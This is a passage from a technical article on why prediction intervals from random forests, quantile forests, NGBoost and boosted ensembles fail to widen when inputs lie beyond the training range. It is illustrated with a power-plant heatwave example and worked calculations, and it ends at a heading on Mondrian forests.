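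The R package *quantregForest*, by Meinshausen and Heinze, stores one randomly chosen training observation per tree and node instead of all of them, but its quantiles still come from training responses, so the same limit applies. *Extrapolation with Quantile Regression Forests*, an example in the documentation of Zillow's Python package, fits a forest to noisy values of $x \sin x$, with training inputs from about 1.9 to 13.1 and test inputs from 0 to 15. The mean response peaks at about 7.9 within the training range but reaches about 14.2 near the upper end of the test range. An interval whose upper end cannot exceed the largest training response is unlikely to cover responses there, and according to the documentation, the standard forest does not provide reliable coverage outside the training data.

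The width of a quantile forest's interval reflects how much responses vary among training points that share a leaf. Part of this variation is aleatoric noise, and the rest is change in the mean within the leaf. The eight hours lie almost on a straight line, so nearly all of the 18 MW width comes from the slope between 16 °C and 24 °C. Neither part depends on how far $x$ is from the data.

Meinshausen proves that $\hat F$ converges to the true distribution as the training set grows, for inputs in a region where the training density is bounded away from zero. The proof shows why the region matters. It assumes that the response distribution changes gradually, by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and it bounds one part of the error at $x$ by

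$$L \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(x)\, \lVert x - X_i \rVert$$

which is $L$ times the average distance from $x$ to the training points in its leaves. Inside the region, this distance goes to zero because the leaves shrink around $x$. At 38 °C it is at least 14 degrees, however many hours below 24 °C the training set contains.

The same article notes that the method can find unusual responses but cannot detect outliers in the inputs, yet it later concludes that a very short interval means a reliable prediction. The evidence for this is cross-validation on five datasets, where the test points come from the same data as the training points. On Boston house prices, all but 10 of 506 observations fell inside their 95% intervals, and the widths varied a lot from house to house. The conclusion seems fair for inputs like those, but it cannot hold for unusual inputs that the method is unable to detect.

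Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, attribute the poor coverage of quantile forests outside the training data mainly to unreliable quantile estimates. Pfister and Bühlmann treat constant extrapolation as an implicit assumption of tree ensembles. This assumption is strong for a quantile forest because the whole distribution of the response, not only its mean, must stay the same beyond the edge of the training data.

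### Out-of-bag intervals

An out-of-bag interval starts from the forest's ordinary prediction and adds a margin based on past errors. Zhang, Zimmerman and colleagues (2019), in *Random Forest Prediction Intervals*, use the fact that each tree's random sample misses some of the training points. With the usual sampling, about 36.8% of the trees miss any given point. The average prediction of those trees, $\hat Y_{(i)}$, is a prediction of $Y_i$ by a smaller forest that did not use it. The difference

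$$D_i = Y_i - \hat Y_{(i)}$$

is the out-of-bag residual. The interval at $x$ is

$$\left[\, \hat Y(x) + D_{[\alpha/2]},\;\; \hat Y(x) + D_{[1-\alpha/2]} \,\right]$$

where $D_{[\tau]}$ is the $\tau$-quantile of all $n$ residuals and $\alpha$ is the permitted miss rate. If the residuals are roughly symmetric, Zhang and colleagues recommend $\hat Y(x)$ plus or minus the $1-\alpha$ quantile of their absolute values. The calculation costs almost nothing extra because one forest supplies both the prediction and the residuals.

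In the four-tree forest, only tree 1 left out the hour at 16 °C. It predicts 448 MW for that hour and the true output was 460 MW, so the residual is 12 MW. Only tree 4 left out the hour at 24 °C. It predicts 454 MW and the true output was 442 MW, so the residual is −12 MW. The eight residuals are ±5.3, ±6.7, ±10.7 and ±12 MW. The 80% quantile of their absolute values is 12 MW, so every interval from this forest is 24 MW wide.

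| | 24 °C | 38 °C |
|---|---|---|
| True mean output | 442 MW | 411 MW |
| Forest prediction | 451 MW | 451 MW |
| Quantile forest, 80% interval | 442 to 460 MW | 442 to 460 MW |
| Coverage with 4 MW noise | 48% | practically 0 |
| Out-of-bag, 80% interval | 439 to 463 MW | 439 to 463 MW |
| Coverage with 4 MW noise | 76% | practically 0 |

Both intervals have less than 80% coverage even at the edge of the training range, because the warm leaves average over hours as cool as 16 °C. The out-of-bag interval has higher coverage at 24 °C because it extends 3 MW below the smallest training response, which a quantile forest's interval cannot do, but this makes no difference at 38 °C.

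A residual combines the noise in one observation with the forest's error at that observation, so the interval's width includes some epistemic uncertainty. But that part of the width reflects the forest's typical error on inputs like the training data. At 38 °C the forest's mean error is 40 MW, while the largest residual used to build the interval is 12 MW.

Bias of this kind can reduce coverage inside the training range too. In one set of simulations, Zhang and colleagues let the mean response peak at the centre of the inputs and fall away on all sides. A forest prediction at the peak is too low because it averages over training points that all have lower means. Coverage there was below the nominal 90% for out-of-bag intervals, quantile forests and a conformal method. When the noise was also largest at the peak, coverage was worst for the two methods with a constant width. More data would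 reduce the bias at the peak by bringing the surrounding training points closer. Beyond the last split, the same averaging error grows with distance, and more data from the training range would not reduce it.

### Weighting the residuals by location

A constant width is a poor fit for data that are noisier in some places than in others. Lu and Hardin (2019), in *A Unified Framework for Random Forest Prediction Error Estimation*, keep the out-of-bag residuals but give more weight to those from training points near $x$. They call a training point a cohabitant of $x$ in a tree if the two reach the same leaf. The weight $v_i(x)$ counts the trees in which point $i$ is both out-of-bag and a cohabitant of $x$, divided by the total of such counts over all training points. The weighted distribution of residuals is

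$$\hat F_E(e \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i(x)\, \mathbb{1}[\,D_i \le e\,]$$

and the interval adds its $\alpha/2$ and $1-\alpha/2$ quantiles to the forest's prediction. In one of their simulations the noise has a standard deviation of 1 on one side of a threshold and 3 on the other. The weighted residuals reflect the difference, while a single overall error estimate does not describe either side.

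In the four-tree forest, the out-of-bag training hours that share a leaf with a cold hour have residuals of ±5.3 and ±10.7 MW, so the interval is about 467 to 489 MW. For a warm hour, the residuals are ±6.7 and ±12 MW, and the interval is again 439 to 463 MW. The width now varies from 21 to 24 MW, but the weights depend only on shared leaves, so they are the same at 38 °C as at 24 °C.

Lu and Hardin also use the weights to estimate the forest's bias at $x$, by averaging $\hat Y_{(i)} - Y_i$ over the cohabitants. This estimate misses the bias that ruins the engineer's interval in a heatwave. For the warm leaf the four errors cancel exactly, so the estimated bias is zero, while the true bias at 38 °C is 40 MW. The estimate is reasonable as an average over the warm training hours, where over-prediction at 22 °C and 24 °C balances under-prediction at 16 °C and 18 °C, but in the heatwave the forest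 only over-predicts.

### What the coverage theorems assume about new data

Several theorems establish coverage for out-of-bag intervals, and all of them require the new point to be drawn independently from the same distribution as the training data. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the response is a mean function plus noise, that the noise has a continuous distribution that doesn't depend on the input, and that the forest's predictions converge to the mean function as the training set grows. Under these conditions, coverage tends to the nominal level.

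Their second theorem, for a fixed input $x$, also requires the forest's prediction at $x$ to converge to the true mean there. At 38 °C the forest converges to a value near the edge of the training data, so this condition fails unless the true mean at 38 °C happens to equal that value.

Wang, Wu and Nettleton (2023) remove several of these assumptions in *Stability of Random Forests and Coverage of Random-Forest Prediction Intervals*. They don't need additive noise, and the forest need not converge to anything. Write $R_i$ for the absolute out-of-bag residuals and $R_{(k)}$ for the $k$-th smallest, with $k = (n+1)(1-\alpha)$ rounded up. Their lower bound, for a forest $\hat Y$, is

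$$P\left(\, |Y - \hat Y(X)| \le R_{(k)} + \varepsilon \,\right) \ge 1 - \alpha - O(\sqrt{\nu})$$

where $\varepsilon$ and $\nu$ are small for large training sets and many trees. The main condition is that the squared response does not have a heavy tail. A matching upper bound holds if the response is continuous, and a further smoothness condition on the errors makes coverage tend to exactly $1-\alpha$.

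The proof relies on stability, meaning that the forest's prediction barely changes when the trees that used a given training point are removed. Stability makes the residuals a good guide to errors on new points from the same distribution, but it doesn't preserve coverage outside the training range. The forest is just as stable there, because every tree gives the same output at 38 °C as at 24 °C, so removing some of the trees changes both predictions by the same amount. However, the errors in a heatwave come from a different distribution, and a very stable prediction can still be 40 MW too high.

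A new point can fall outside the training range even under the theorems' assumption, but too rarely to affect the result. The coolest 75% of hours in the *Combined Cycle Power Plant* data number 7,176. Another hour from the same distribution has at most a 2 in 7,177 chance of setting a new high or low on a given feature, and at most an 8 in 7,177 chance, or about 0.1%, of doing so on at least one of the four features. A method could miss every such hour and still have 95% coverage overall.

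Meinshausen's convergence result and Lu and Hardin's set-up assume the same kind of sampling. Lu and Hardin prove convergence for a stricter version of their estimator and rely on simulations for the practical one described above. None of these results applies to extrapolation, so a loss of coverage outside the training range does not contradict them.

### Boosting the two ends separately

Gradient boosting can aim directly at a quantile if it replaces the squared error with the quantile loss, also called the pinball loss. For a response $y$ and a predicted quantile $q$ at level $\tau$, the loss is

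$$L_\tau(y, q) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y - q) & \text{if } y > q \\ (1-\tau)\,(q - y) & \text{if } y \le q \end{cases}$$

At $\tau = 0.975$, a response 10 MW above the prediction $q$ has a loss of 9.75, and one 10 MW below it has a loss of 0.25. Raising $q$ slightly therefore lowers the expected loss as long as more than 2.5% of responses lie above it. The expected loss is lowest where $P(Y \le q) = \tau$, which is the definition of the quantile.

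A 95% interval takes two models, one with $\tau = 0.025$ and one with $\tau = 0.975$. Each starts from the corresponding quantile of the training responses. In every round, the algorithm fits a tree to the gradients of the loss, which take only two values depending on whether each response is above or below the current prediction. It then sets each leaf's output to the value that reduces the loss most, a general rule that *NGBoost* (Duan, Avati and colleagues, 2019) describes. For squared error this value is the average residual in the leaf, and for the pinball loss it is the $\tau$-quantile of those residuals.

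For the lower end of an 80% interval on the eight hours, the model starts at 442 MW, the 10% quantile of the responses. If each leaf must hold at least four hours, the only possible cut is at 14 °C. The cold hours have residuals of 28, 32, 40 and 44 MW, with a 10% quantile of 28 MW. The warm hours have residuals of 0, 4, 14 and 18 MW, with a 10% quantile of 0 MW. Without a learning rate, the lower end rises to 470 MW for temperatures below 14 °C and stays at 442 MW for those above it, including 38 °C.

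The two models choose their cuts independently, so one end of the interval may stop changing before the other. The width can still change between the two models' last splits, but it is fixed beyond the higher one. Unlike a quantile forest, boosting can place an end outside the range of the training responses. Shen and Meinshausen mention that quantiles estimated by separate models can cross, leaving the lower end above the upper one. If they cross at the clipped point, they cross at every input that clips to it. A quantile forest avoids crossing because both ends come from one distribution.

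The two boosted ends of the interval describe the spread of responses in the training data. Widening the interval where data are missing does not lower the pinball loss, because every term of the loss comes from a training point. There are no training points at 38 °C, so the model's predictions there do not affect the loss.

### NGBoost

NGBoost, the method that Duan and colleagues introduce, predicts the parameters of a whole distribution. With a normal distribution these are the mean $\mu$ and the logarithm of the standard deviation, $\log \sigma$. (The logarithm keeps $\sigma$ positive.) Writing the pair as $\theta$, the prediction after $M$ rounds is

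$$\theta(x) = \theta^{(0)} - \eta \sum_{m=1}^{M} \rho^{(m)} f^{(m)}(x)$$

where $\theta^{(0)}$ is the best single normal distribution for all the training responses, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $f^{(m)}$ is a pair of trees and $\rho^{(m)}$ is a step size that both trees share. A 95% interval is $\mu(x) \pm 1.96\,\sigma(x)$.

Each round takes a step that improves the log-likelihood of the training data. NGBoost uses the natural gradient, which rescales the ordinary gradient according to how much a change in the parameters changes the distribution. Duan and colleagues found that with ordinary gradients, points that happened to lie near the initial mean dominated the learning. For the normal distribution the rescaled steps are simple. The first tree is fitted to move $\mu$ by the residual $y - \mu$, as in ordinary boosting, and the second to move $\log \sigma$ by

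$$\frac{1}{2}\left( \frac{(y - \mu)^2}{\sigma^2} - 1 \right)$$

This is positive where squared residuals are larger than $\sigma^2$ and negative where they are smaller. Once the two match on average in every leaf, the second tree makes no further correction.

If all the trees split the eight hours at 14 °C, the model converges to the mean and standard deviation of the responses on each side. For the warm hours these are 451 MW and 7.3 MW, which gives an 80% interval of 441.7 to 460.3 MW, almost the same as the quantile forest's. Both parameters are sums of tree outputs, which are constant above 14 °C, so the interval at 38 °C is identical.

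$\sigma$ does not account for uncertainty about the function. If the four warm hours were 4,000 hours with the same mean and scatter, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ would stay the same, although the mean would be known far more precisely. In the earlier 15 °C example, NGBoost would estimate the 4 MW of hourly noise, but not the 1 MW standard error or the error from assuming a flat response. *Multivariate Probabilistic Regression with Natural Gradient Boosting* (2021) describes the output as including a measure of aleatoric uncertainty. In *On Uncertainty Estimation by Tree-based Surrogate Models in Sequential Model-based Optimization*, Kim and Choi (2022) fit several models to five noisy points from a sine curve. They wanted a spread that was small near the points and large elsewhere, and they class NGBoost among the models that rely on aleatoric uncertainty instead.

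An NGBoost interval can nevertheless widen in a gap in the training data, which is easy to mistake for a response to the missing data. Suppose heat doubles the noise in dry hours and humidity doubles it in cool hours. A model with one-cut trees adds these effects on $\log \sigma$, so it can predict four times the noise for a hot and humid hour, even with no such hour in the training data. The extra width comes from the model's assumption that the two effects multiply. If heat and humidity each halved the noise, the same model would give its narrowest interval in the gap.

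### Whether a higher level or larger leaves would help

Raising the nominal level, for example from 95% to 99.9%, widens the interval and improves coverage close to the edge of the training range. But coverage still falls to about one half at a distance of $w/b$ from the edge, so increasing the half-width $w$ only moves that point outward by a fixed distance.

This tradeoff is poor. For example, the single tree from the previous section predicts 444 MW for all hours above 20 °C. That prediction is correct at 23 °C, but actual output falls by 2.2 MW per degree, with normally distributed noise of 4 MW.

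| Nominal level | Half-width | Temperature where coverage is about one half |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 7.8 MW | 26.6 °C |
| 99% | 10.3 MW | 27.7 °C |
| 99.9% | 13.2 MW | 29.0 °C |
| 99.99% | 15.6 MW | 30.1 °C |

Starting from a 99% interval, each tenfold cut in the permitted miss rate extends the temperature range the interval covers by a little over one degree. To contain even half of the responses at 38 °C, the interval would need a half-width of 33 MW, or 8.25 standard deviations, which corresponds to a miss rate of roughly 1 in 6 quadrillion.

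No training set could give a finite interval at such a level. In the theorem of Wang, Wu and Nettleton, the rank $k$ exceeds $n$ once the miss rate is below $1/(n+1)$, and by convention the interval is then infinite. With 7,176 training hours, the highest level with a finite interval is about 99.986%. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) notes the same limit for classical conformal prediction and recommends methods designed for extreme quantiles. One of them, by Pasche and colleagues, fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for tails, to the errors on held-out data. This extrapolates the size of very rare errors at familiar inputs, whereas a 40 MW error is normal in a heatwave because the mean has moved.

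A quantile forest's prediction interval cannot extend below the smallest training response or above the largest, so raising the nominal coverage level beyond a certain point does not widen the interval.

Larger leaves are even less useful. They widen the interval because each leaf contains more varied responses, but they also pull the prediction towards the overall average. In the extreme case, the four trees make no cuts. The quantile forest's 80% interval becomes 442 to 486 MW, with its lower end unchanged. The forest's prediction rises from 451 to 464.5 MW, and the largest absolute out-of-bag residual rises from 12 to 25.3 MW. An interval based on that residual runs from 439.2 to 489.8 MW. It is more than twice as wide as before, but the added width is all at the upper end, away from the heatwave.

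A fixed half-width can be enough if the engineer knows how far conditions will go beyond the training range and how steeply output will fall. Keeping 95% coverage at 38 °C would take a half-width of about 40 MW around the tree's prediction of 444 MW. An out-of-bag interval has only one width, so it would also be about 80 MW wide on mild days, although the outputs in the whole training set span only 44 MW. The engineer would have to estimate the slope used to choose that width from knowledge of the plant, because the forest's prediction is flat above the last split.

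## Intervals built from disagreement between trees or models

The intervals in the previous section get their width from the spread of responses or errors in the training data. Another approach fits several models to the same data and measures how far apart their predictions are. Models that all fit the data will make similar predictions where there are data, but their predictions can differ elsewhere. In *Uncertainty in Gradient Boosting via Ensembles*, Malinin, Prokhorenkova and Ustimenko (2020) treat each fitted model as one possible explanation of the training data and estimate epistemic uncertainty from how much the predictions differ. If the models diverged in a heatwave, the interval would widen and the engineer would have a warning.

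### Variance between the trees of a forest

A random forest already consists of many models, so measuring their disagreement costs almost nothing. For an input $x$, let $\mu_b(x)$ and $\sigma_b^2(x)$ be the mean and variance of the training responses in the leaf that $x$ reaches in tree $b$. With $B$ trees and a forest prediction of $\bar\mu(x)$, the law of total variance gives

$$\sigma^2(x) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \sigma_b^2(x) + \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \left(\mu_b(x) - \bar\mu(x)\right)^2$$

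People usually interpret the first term, the average variance within leaves, as noise and the second, the variance between the trees, as epistemic uncertainty. Kim and Choi treat the total as the variance of a normal distribution, so a 95% interval is $\bar\mu(x) \pm 1.96\,\sigma(x)$.

The table applies the formula to the four-tree forest from the previous section, at one temperature in the middle of the data, one at the edge and one far beyond it.

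| | 14.5 °C | 24 °C | 38 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree 1 | 475.3 MW | 448.0 MW | 448.0 MW |
| Tree 2 | 449.3 MW | 449.3 MW | 449.3 MW |
| Tree 3 | 452.7 MW | 452.7 MW | 452.7 MW |
| Tree 4 | 454.0 MW | 454.0 MW | 454.0 MW |
| Mean of leaf variances | 44.7 | 47.1 | 47.1 |
| Variance between trees | 105.0 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Total standard deviation | 12.2 MW | 7.3 MW | 7.3 MW |
| Error of the forest's mean | about 6 MW | 9 MW | 40 MW |

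The values at 24 °C and 38 °C are identical because both hours fall in the same leaves. The 95% interval runs from about 437 to 465 MW at both, while the true mean at 38 °C is 411 MW. The trees' predictions differ most at 14.5 °C, where the forest's error is smallest. Tree 1 splits at 15 °C and the others at 13 or 14 °C, so only tree 1 groups this hour with the cold ones. Variance between trees is high where their splits differ, and no tree splits beyond the data.

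The total at 24 °C, 53.0, is also the variance of the four warm outputs (442, 446, 456 and 460 MW). They match because pooling the leaves of all the trees gives the weighted distribution that a quantile regression forest uses, and the law of total variance splits the variance of that distribution into the two parts summed here. The split may be informative, but the sum adds no information beyond what the quantile forest already provides. Adding more trees only makes the estimate of the same quantity more precise.

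Outside the training range, the variance can fall to zero. Suppose every tree trains on all eight hours, picks its thresholds at random and keeps splitting until each leaf holds one hour. Their predictions then differ at 23 °C, because some trees split below it and some above. At 38 °C they all predict 442 MW, the output of the hottest training hour, and the variance within that leaf is also zero. Kim and Choi report that the uncertainty of one of their forest variants does go to zero outside the training range. Becker, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in their R package paper *mlr3mbo*, mention a common safeguard, a minimum variance such as 0.01 for leaves with very little spread, but this minimum is the same at 38 °C as at 24 °C.

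### What the jackknife estimates

The jackknife measures how much a prediction changes when the model loses one training point. A forest makes this cheap, because some of its trees never used that point. Let $t_b(x)$ be the prediction of tree $b$ and $\bar f(x)$ the average over all $B$ trees. Let $\delta_i(x)$ be the difference between that average and the average over only the trees that did not use point $i$, and let $v(x)$ be the variance between trees. With $n$ training points, the estimate that Becker and colleagues give comes to

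$$\hat\sigma_J^2(x) = \frac{n-1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i(x)^2 - (e-1)\,\frac{n}{B}\,v(x)$$

or zero if this is negative. Here $e \approx 2.718$, and the second term removes the random variation that comes from having a limited number of trees.

The infinitesimal jackknife changes the weight of each training point slightly instead of removing the point. In a forest this comes down to a covariance across trees between $N_{b,i}$, the number of times point $i$ appears in the sample for tree $b$, and that tree's prediction:

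$$\hat\sigma_{IJ}^2(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{Cov}_b\left(N_{b,i},\, t_b(x)\right)^2$$

If the trees' predictions vary with the presence of a particular hour, that hour contributes to the variance.

Both formulas use the input only through the predictions $t_b(x)$, so both give the same value at 38 °C as at 24 °C. But there is a more basic reason why they can't measure the error of extrapolation. They estimate how much the prediction would vary if the engineer drew a new training set of the same size from the same source. The expected squared error of a prediction has another part:

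$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\bar f(x) - g(x))^2\right] = \mathrm{Var}\left(\bar f(x)\right) + \left(\mathbb{E}[\bar f(x)] - g(x)\right)^2$$

where $g(x)$ is the true mean. The jackknife estimates the first term, and the second is the squared bias. In the four-tree forest, the trees that missed the hour at 24 °C predict 454 MW for a heatwave, and those that missed the hour at 16 °C predict 448 MW. The other omissions give values between these two. None comes near 411 MW, because every version of the training set consists of hours at or below 24 °C.

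This variance becomes a worse warning as more data of the same kind are added. With very many cool hours and small leaves, it would shrink towards zero and the prediction at 38 °C would settle near 442 MW, the mean at the edge of the training range, but the error would still be about 31 MW. Even inside the training range, a jackknife variance gives only a confidence interval, which is too narrow for single hours.

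### What Bayesian optimisation learned about forests

Bayesian optimisation searches for the best input to an expensive process using as few trials as possible. After each trial, the algorithm refits a surrogate model, a cheap approximation of the process, and uses it to choose the next input. A common score for a quantity to be maximised is the upper confidence bound

$$\mathrm{UCB}(x) = \mu(x) + \kappa\,\sigma(x)$$

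where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the surrogate's prediction and standard deviation, and $\kappa$ sets how much the search values uncertainty. The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, a model of smooth functions whose uncertainty typically grows with distance from the data until it reaches a preset level. Forests are a popular alternative because they are faster and handle categories well. With a forest, though, every input past the edge has the same score as its clipped point, so the search has no reason to go further out.

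Kim and Choi compared tree models on five noisy points from a sine curve to find ones that behave more like a Gaussian process. They measured each model's difference from the Gaussian process with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two predicted distributions are identical. They also proposed their own model, the BwO forest.

| Model | Divergence with 5 points | Divergence with 50 points |
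|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 1.38 | 0.00 |
| BART | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| Mondrian forest | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| NGBoost | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Extremely randomised trees | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| BwO forest | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Kim and Choi trace the random forest's poor result to two features. First, it uses the best thresholds instead of random ones, so many trees split in the same places and the variance stays constant over long stretches. Second, five draws with replacement from five data points include only 3.4 different points on average, so many trees miss data they should fit. The BwO forest uses random thresholds and draws samples four times as large as the dataset, which raises the average to 4.9 different points. As a result, its trees give nearly the same predictions at the data points and different ones between them.

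These changes help between the training points but not outside their range, because the random thresholds still lie between the smallest and largest values in the data. Kim and Choi acknowledge that the uncertainty outside the training range should be larger than in their results, even if the prediction is wrong, and leave the problem to future work. Their preliminary experiments suggested that adding noise to the duplicated points might help.

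In *Asynchronous Decentralized Bayesian Optimization for Large Scale Hyperparameter Optimization*, Egelé, Balaprakash and colleagues (2022) came to the same conclusion while tuning neural networks on a supercomputer. With default settings, the variance of scikit-learn's random forest remained constant in unexplored areas. Choosing split thresholds at random made the variance comparable to a Gaussian process's between data points, but it was still constant in extrapolation.

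Some optimisers work around the problem by using something other than the forest to explore. SMAC, a widely used forest-based optimiser, tries a random input with a certain probability. Deng and Lindauer (2021) explain in *Searching in the Forest for Local Bayesian Optimization* that it does this because forests can have poor uncertainty estimates, and that the random trials guarantee the search eventually finds the optimum. Their method uses a forest to pick a promising region and then fits a Gaussian process there.

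Styrud, Mayr and colleagues (2023), in *BeBOP*, changed the uncertainty estimate itself. They were tuning the parameters of robot programs in simulation, and they added a term to the forest's standard deviation that grows with the distance to the nearest observation:

$$\sigma_{\text{new}}(x) = \sigma(x) + k \min_i \lVert x - x_i \rVert$$

The new estimate did at least as well as the standard one on seven of eight tasks, which included opening a door and inserting a peg. The exception was the easy task of stacking blocks. With the standard estimate, the search failed on the harder tasks even after more iterations. This is good evidence that the missing growth in variance matters in practice.

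The same term could widen a prediction interval, but the value of $k$ would then matter much more. An optimiser uses $k$ mainly to rank candidate inputs, and each trial corrects its mistakes, whereas an interval at 38 °C has to contain the output of an hour that the engineer has not observed. With the four-tree forest's prediction of 451 MW and standard deviation of 7.3 MW, 95% coverage would require a $k$ of about 1.2 MW per degree. That value depends on how steeply output really falls, which can't be determined from the forest.

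In describing their 2026 software, Becker and colleagues still call the methods for getting uncertainty from a forest "more or less heuristic", and say that with few data, Gaussian processes often have better-calibrated uncertainty and extrapolate more smoothly. In their tests on numeric problems, replacing the Gaussian process in the best configuration with a forest lowered the benchmark score by 0.20. The choice of variance formula mattered less on problems that mix numbers and categories, where they used forests throughout. Switching from total variance to the jackknife lowered the score by 0.08, and switching to the variance between trees alone lowered it by 0.05.

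Forests can still be excellent surrogates. In *Frugal Bayesian Optimization*, Krokidas, Rekatsinas and colleagues (2026) compared four surrogates on eight standard test functions and nine real problems, including the design of materials and pressure tanks. On the test functions, the random forest progressed fastest per unit of computing time, and NGBoost needed the fewest trials on six of the eight. The Gaussian process was last or second to last on most of them. This conflicts with the ranking in Becker and colleagues' numeric tests, so the best surrogate probably depends on the problem and the budget. Neither comparison measures interval coverage. An optimiser with 1,000 trials can do well with a crude $\sigma$ because it keeps collecting data in the regions where it makes predictions, whereas the engineer must rely on the forecast before any data from hot hours are available.

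### Ensembles of boosted models

Each tree in a boosted model corrects the errors of the trees before it, so the spread between trees does not measure disagreement about the response. Malinin and colleagues therefore train several complete boosted models, and they compare several ways of making these models differ. Each model predicts a mean $\mu_m$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_m$, as NGBoost does. The total variance is again the average of the $\sigma_m^2$ plus the variance of the $\mu_m$, which is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

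Independent stochastic models can be trained by giving each model a different random seed and fitting each tree to a random part of the data. This method is simple, but the spread of the models' predictions is not guaranteed to match any particular notion of uncertainty.

**Langevin boosting.** Each round adds Gaussian noise to the gradients before fitting the tree $h^{(t)}$, and shrinks the existing model slightly before adding the tree:

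$$F^{(t)}(x) = (1 - \gamma\epsilon)\,F^{(t-1)}(x) + \epsilon\,h^{(t)}(x)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the learning rate and $\gamma$ controls the shrinkage. With the right amounts of noise and shrinkage, the distribution of the models converges to a Bayesian posterior, which is the distribution implied by a prior and the data.

**Virtual ensembles.** A single Langevin model with 1,000 trees contains shorter models, made up of its first 550 trees, its first 600 and so on. Malinin and colleagues use ten of these as the ensemble. This takes no more computation than one model, but the ten members share most of their trees and their predictions are highly correlated.

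This posterior doesn't cover every possibility the data leave open, because it is a distribution over sums of trees, and each sum is flat past its last split. The prior gives zero probability to output that keeps falling, so no amount of sampling can produce it.

Malinin and colleagues tested the idea on a dataset with 81 combinations of two categorical features, each with nine values. They left out a heart-shaped block of combinations and generated 1,000 examples for each of the others. Disagreement between ten Langevin models perfectly separated the empty block from the rest. A second test used continuous features and three classes of points arranged in a spiral. Disagreement was again higher in some regions without data, but it was also high along the borders between classes, probably because the models placed their thresholds slightly differently there, as the four trees do around 14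 °C.

In both tests, the variance between models was much smaller than the noise the models estimated. It therefore adds little to the total variance, so an interval based on the total can stay almost as narrow in a gap as elsewhere, even if the disagreement alone would reveal the gap.

On real datasets, including the power-plant data, the test was whether disagreement could be used to distinguish ordinary test rows from foreign ones. For most datasets, the foreign rows came from a collection of song recordings. The score is the probability that a random foreign row has higher uncertainty than a random ordinary row, so 50% is no better than chance.

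| Dataset | One boosted model, total uncertainty | Ten Langevin models, disagreement | Virtual ensemble, disagreement | Random forests, disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant | 47% | 73% | 57% | 65% |
| Concrete strength | 80% | 92% | 56% | 80% |
| Building energy | 69% | 100% | 32% | 100% |
| Yacht hulls | 57% | 60% | 40% | 52% |
| Robot arm | 43% | 45% | 45% | 48% |

Disagreement between full models is clearly useful here and beats the uncertainty of a single model on all five datasets, but it is unreliable. It ranks more than a quarter of the power-plant pairs in the wrong order, even though one row in each pair describes a song, and it scores below chance on the robot-arm data. Virtual ensembles did worse on most of the regression datasets but better on classification datasets with categorical features.

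Disagreement was a poor guide to errors on ordinary rows. On a scale where 0 is random and 100 is perfect, ranking the power-plant predictions by disagreement scored 9, while ranking them by total uncertainty scored 33. A single model scored 32, so the ensemble barely improved the ranking.

Haas and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction*, extend these ensembles to ordered categories such as credit ratings. Across 23 datasets, their new uncertainty measures improved error detection and were competitive at detecting inputs unlike the training data.

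### Why disagreement can flag a gap but not a distance

A score of 100% is compatible with the clipped-point argument. A foreign row may be out of range on many features at once, in which case its clipped point is a corner of the training range. With four features there are 16 such corners. A corner combines extreme values in a way that may be unlike any training row, and the models can disagree strongly there. The ensemble detects this unusual corner, and moving the row ten times further out would not change its score because the clipped point would stay the same.

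Clipping a heatwave hour to the training range may not produce an unusual combination of inputs. If the hottest hours in the records also had the highest exhaust vacuum and the lowest humidity, an even hotter hour with the same pattern would clip to a point close to real data. The models would agree there, and just as much at 38 °C.

Models can, however, disagree about gaps inside the training range, as a variant of the earlier three-hour example shows. Suppose a cool, dry hour produced 480 MW, a hot, dry one 460 MW and a cool, humid one 470 MW. For a hot, humid hour, a tree that splits on temperature first predicts 460 MW, because it groups that hour with the hot one. A tree that splits on humidity first predicts 470 MW. A boosted model with one-cut trees adds the two effects and approaches 450 MW. All three models fit the known hours, so they disagree only on the missing combination, where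 their predictions have a standard deviation of about 8 MW.

But this signal can fail. In the original version of the example, the cool, humid hour also produced 460 MW. Both trees then predict 460 MW for the missing combination, so a forest of such trees shows no disagreement. If heat and humidity reinforce each other, the true output could be 430 MW, below every prediction.

Ustimenko, Beliakov and Prokhorenkova (2022), in *Gradient Boosting Performs Gaussian Process Inference*, provide a way to see both effects in one formula. They prove that a regularised and suitably randomised form of boosting converges to the mean prediction of a Gaussian process. Such a process has a kernel $K(x, x')$, which gives the covariance between the function's values at two inputs before the model has used any data. Here the kernel is an average over possible trees. For a single tree, it is zero if the inputs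 fall in different leaves, and

$$\frac{n}{\max\{n_j, 1\}}$$

if both fall in leaf $j$, where $n_j$ is the number of training points in that leaf and $n$ is the total. After training on inputs $X$, the remaining variance at $x$ is proportional to

$$K(x,x) - K(x,X)\left(K(X,X) + \lambda I\right)^{-1}K(X,x)$$

where $\lambda$ depends on the noise. The subtracted term is the reduction in uncertainty due to the data.

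With the usual Gaussian process kernels, the covariance with the data fades as $x$ moves away from them, so the subtracted term shrinks and the variance rises. With the tree kernel, 38 °C and 24 °C share a leaf in every tree whose thresholds lie within the training range, so they have the same covariances with the data and the same remaining variance. Observations from hours at 24 °C therefore reduce the uncertainty equally at both temperatures.

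In a gap, the same formula gives a high variance. The trees in this algorithm apply the same cut to every node at a given level, so a leaf can have no training points. If the hot and humid hour falls in an empty leaf, its covariance with every training point is zero in that tree, and the term for its own variance is $n$, the largest possible value. If the tree divides 9,000 training hours equally among the other three leaves, the term is 3 for an hour in any of those leaves.

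Ustimenko and colleagues also use this result to build an ensemble. They draw a random function from the prior, subtract its values from the training responses, fit a boosted model to the remainder, and add the random function back. Repeating this produces models that agree where the data constrain them and vary elsewhere. They report that this detects inputs unlike the training data better than the ensembles of Malinin and colleagues do. But each random function is also a sum of trees and is flat past the edge of the training range, so the data at 24 °C also constrain each model's prediction at 38 °C.

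### Mondrian forests as a possible exception

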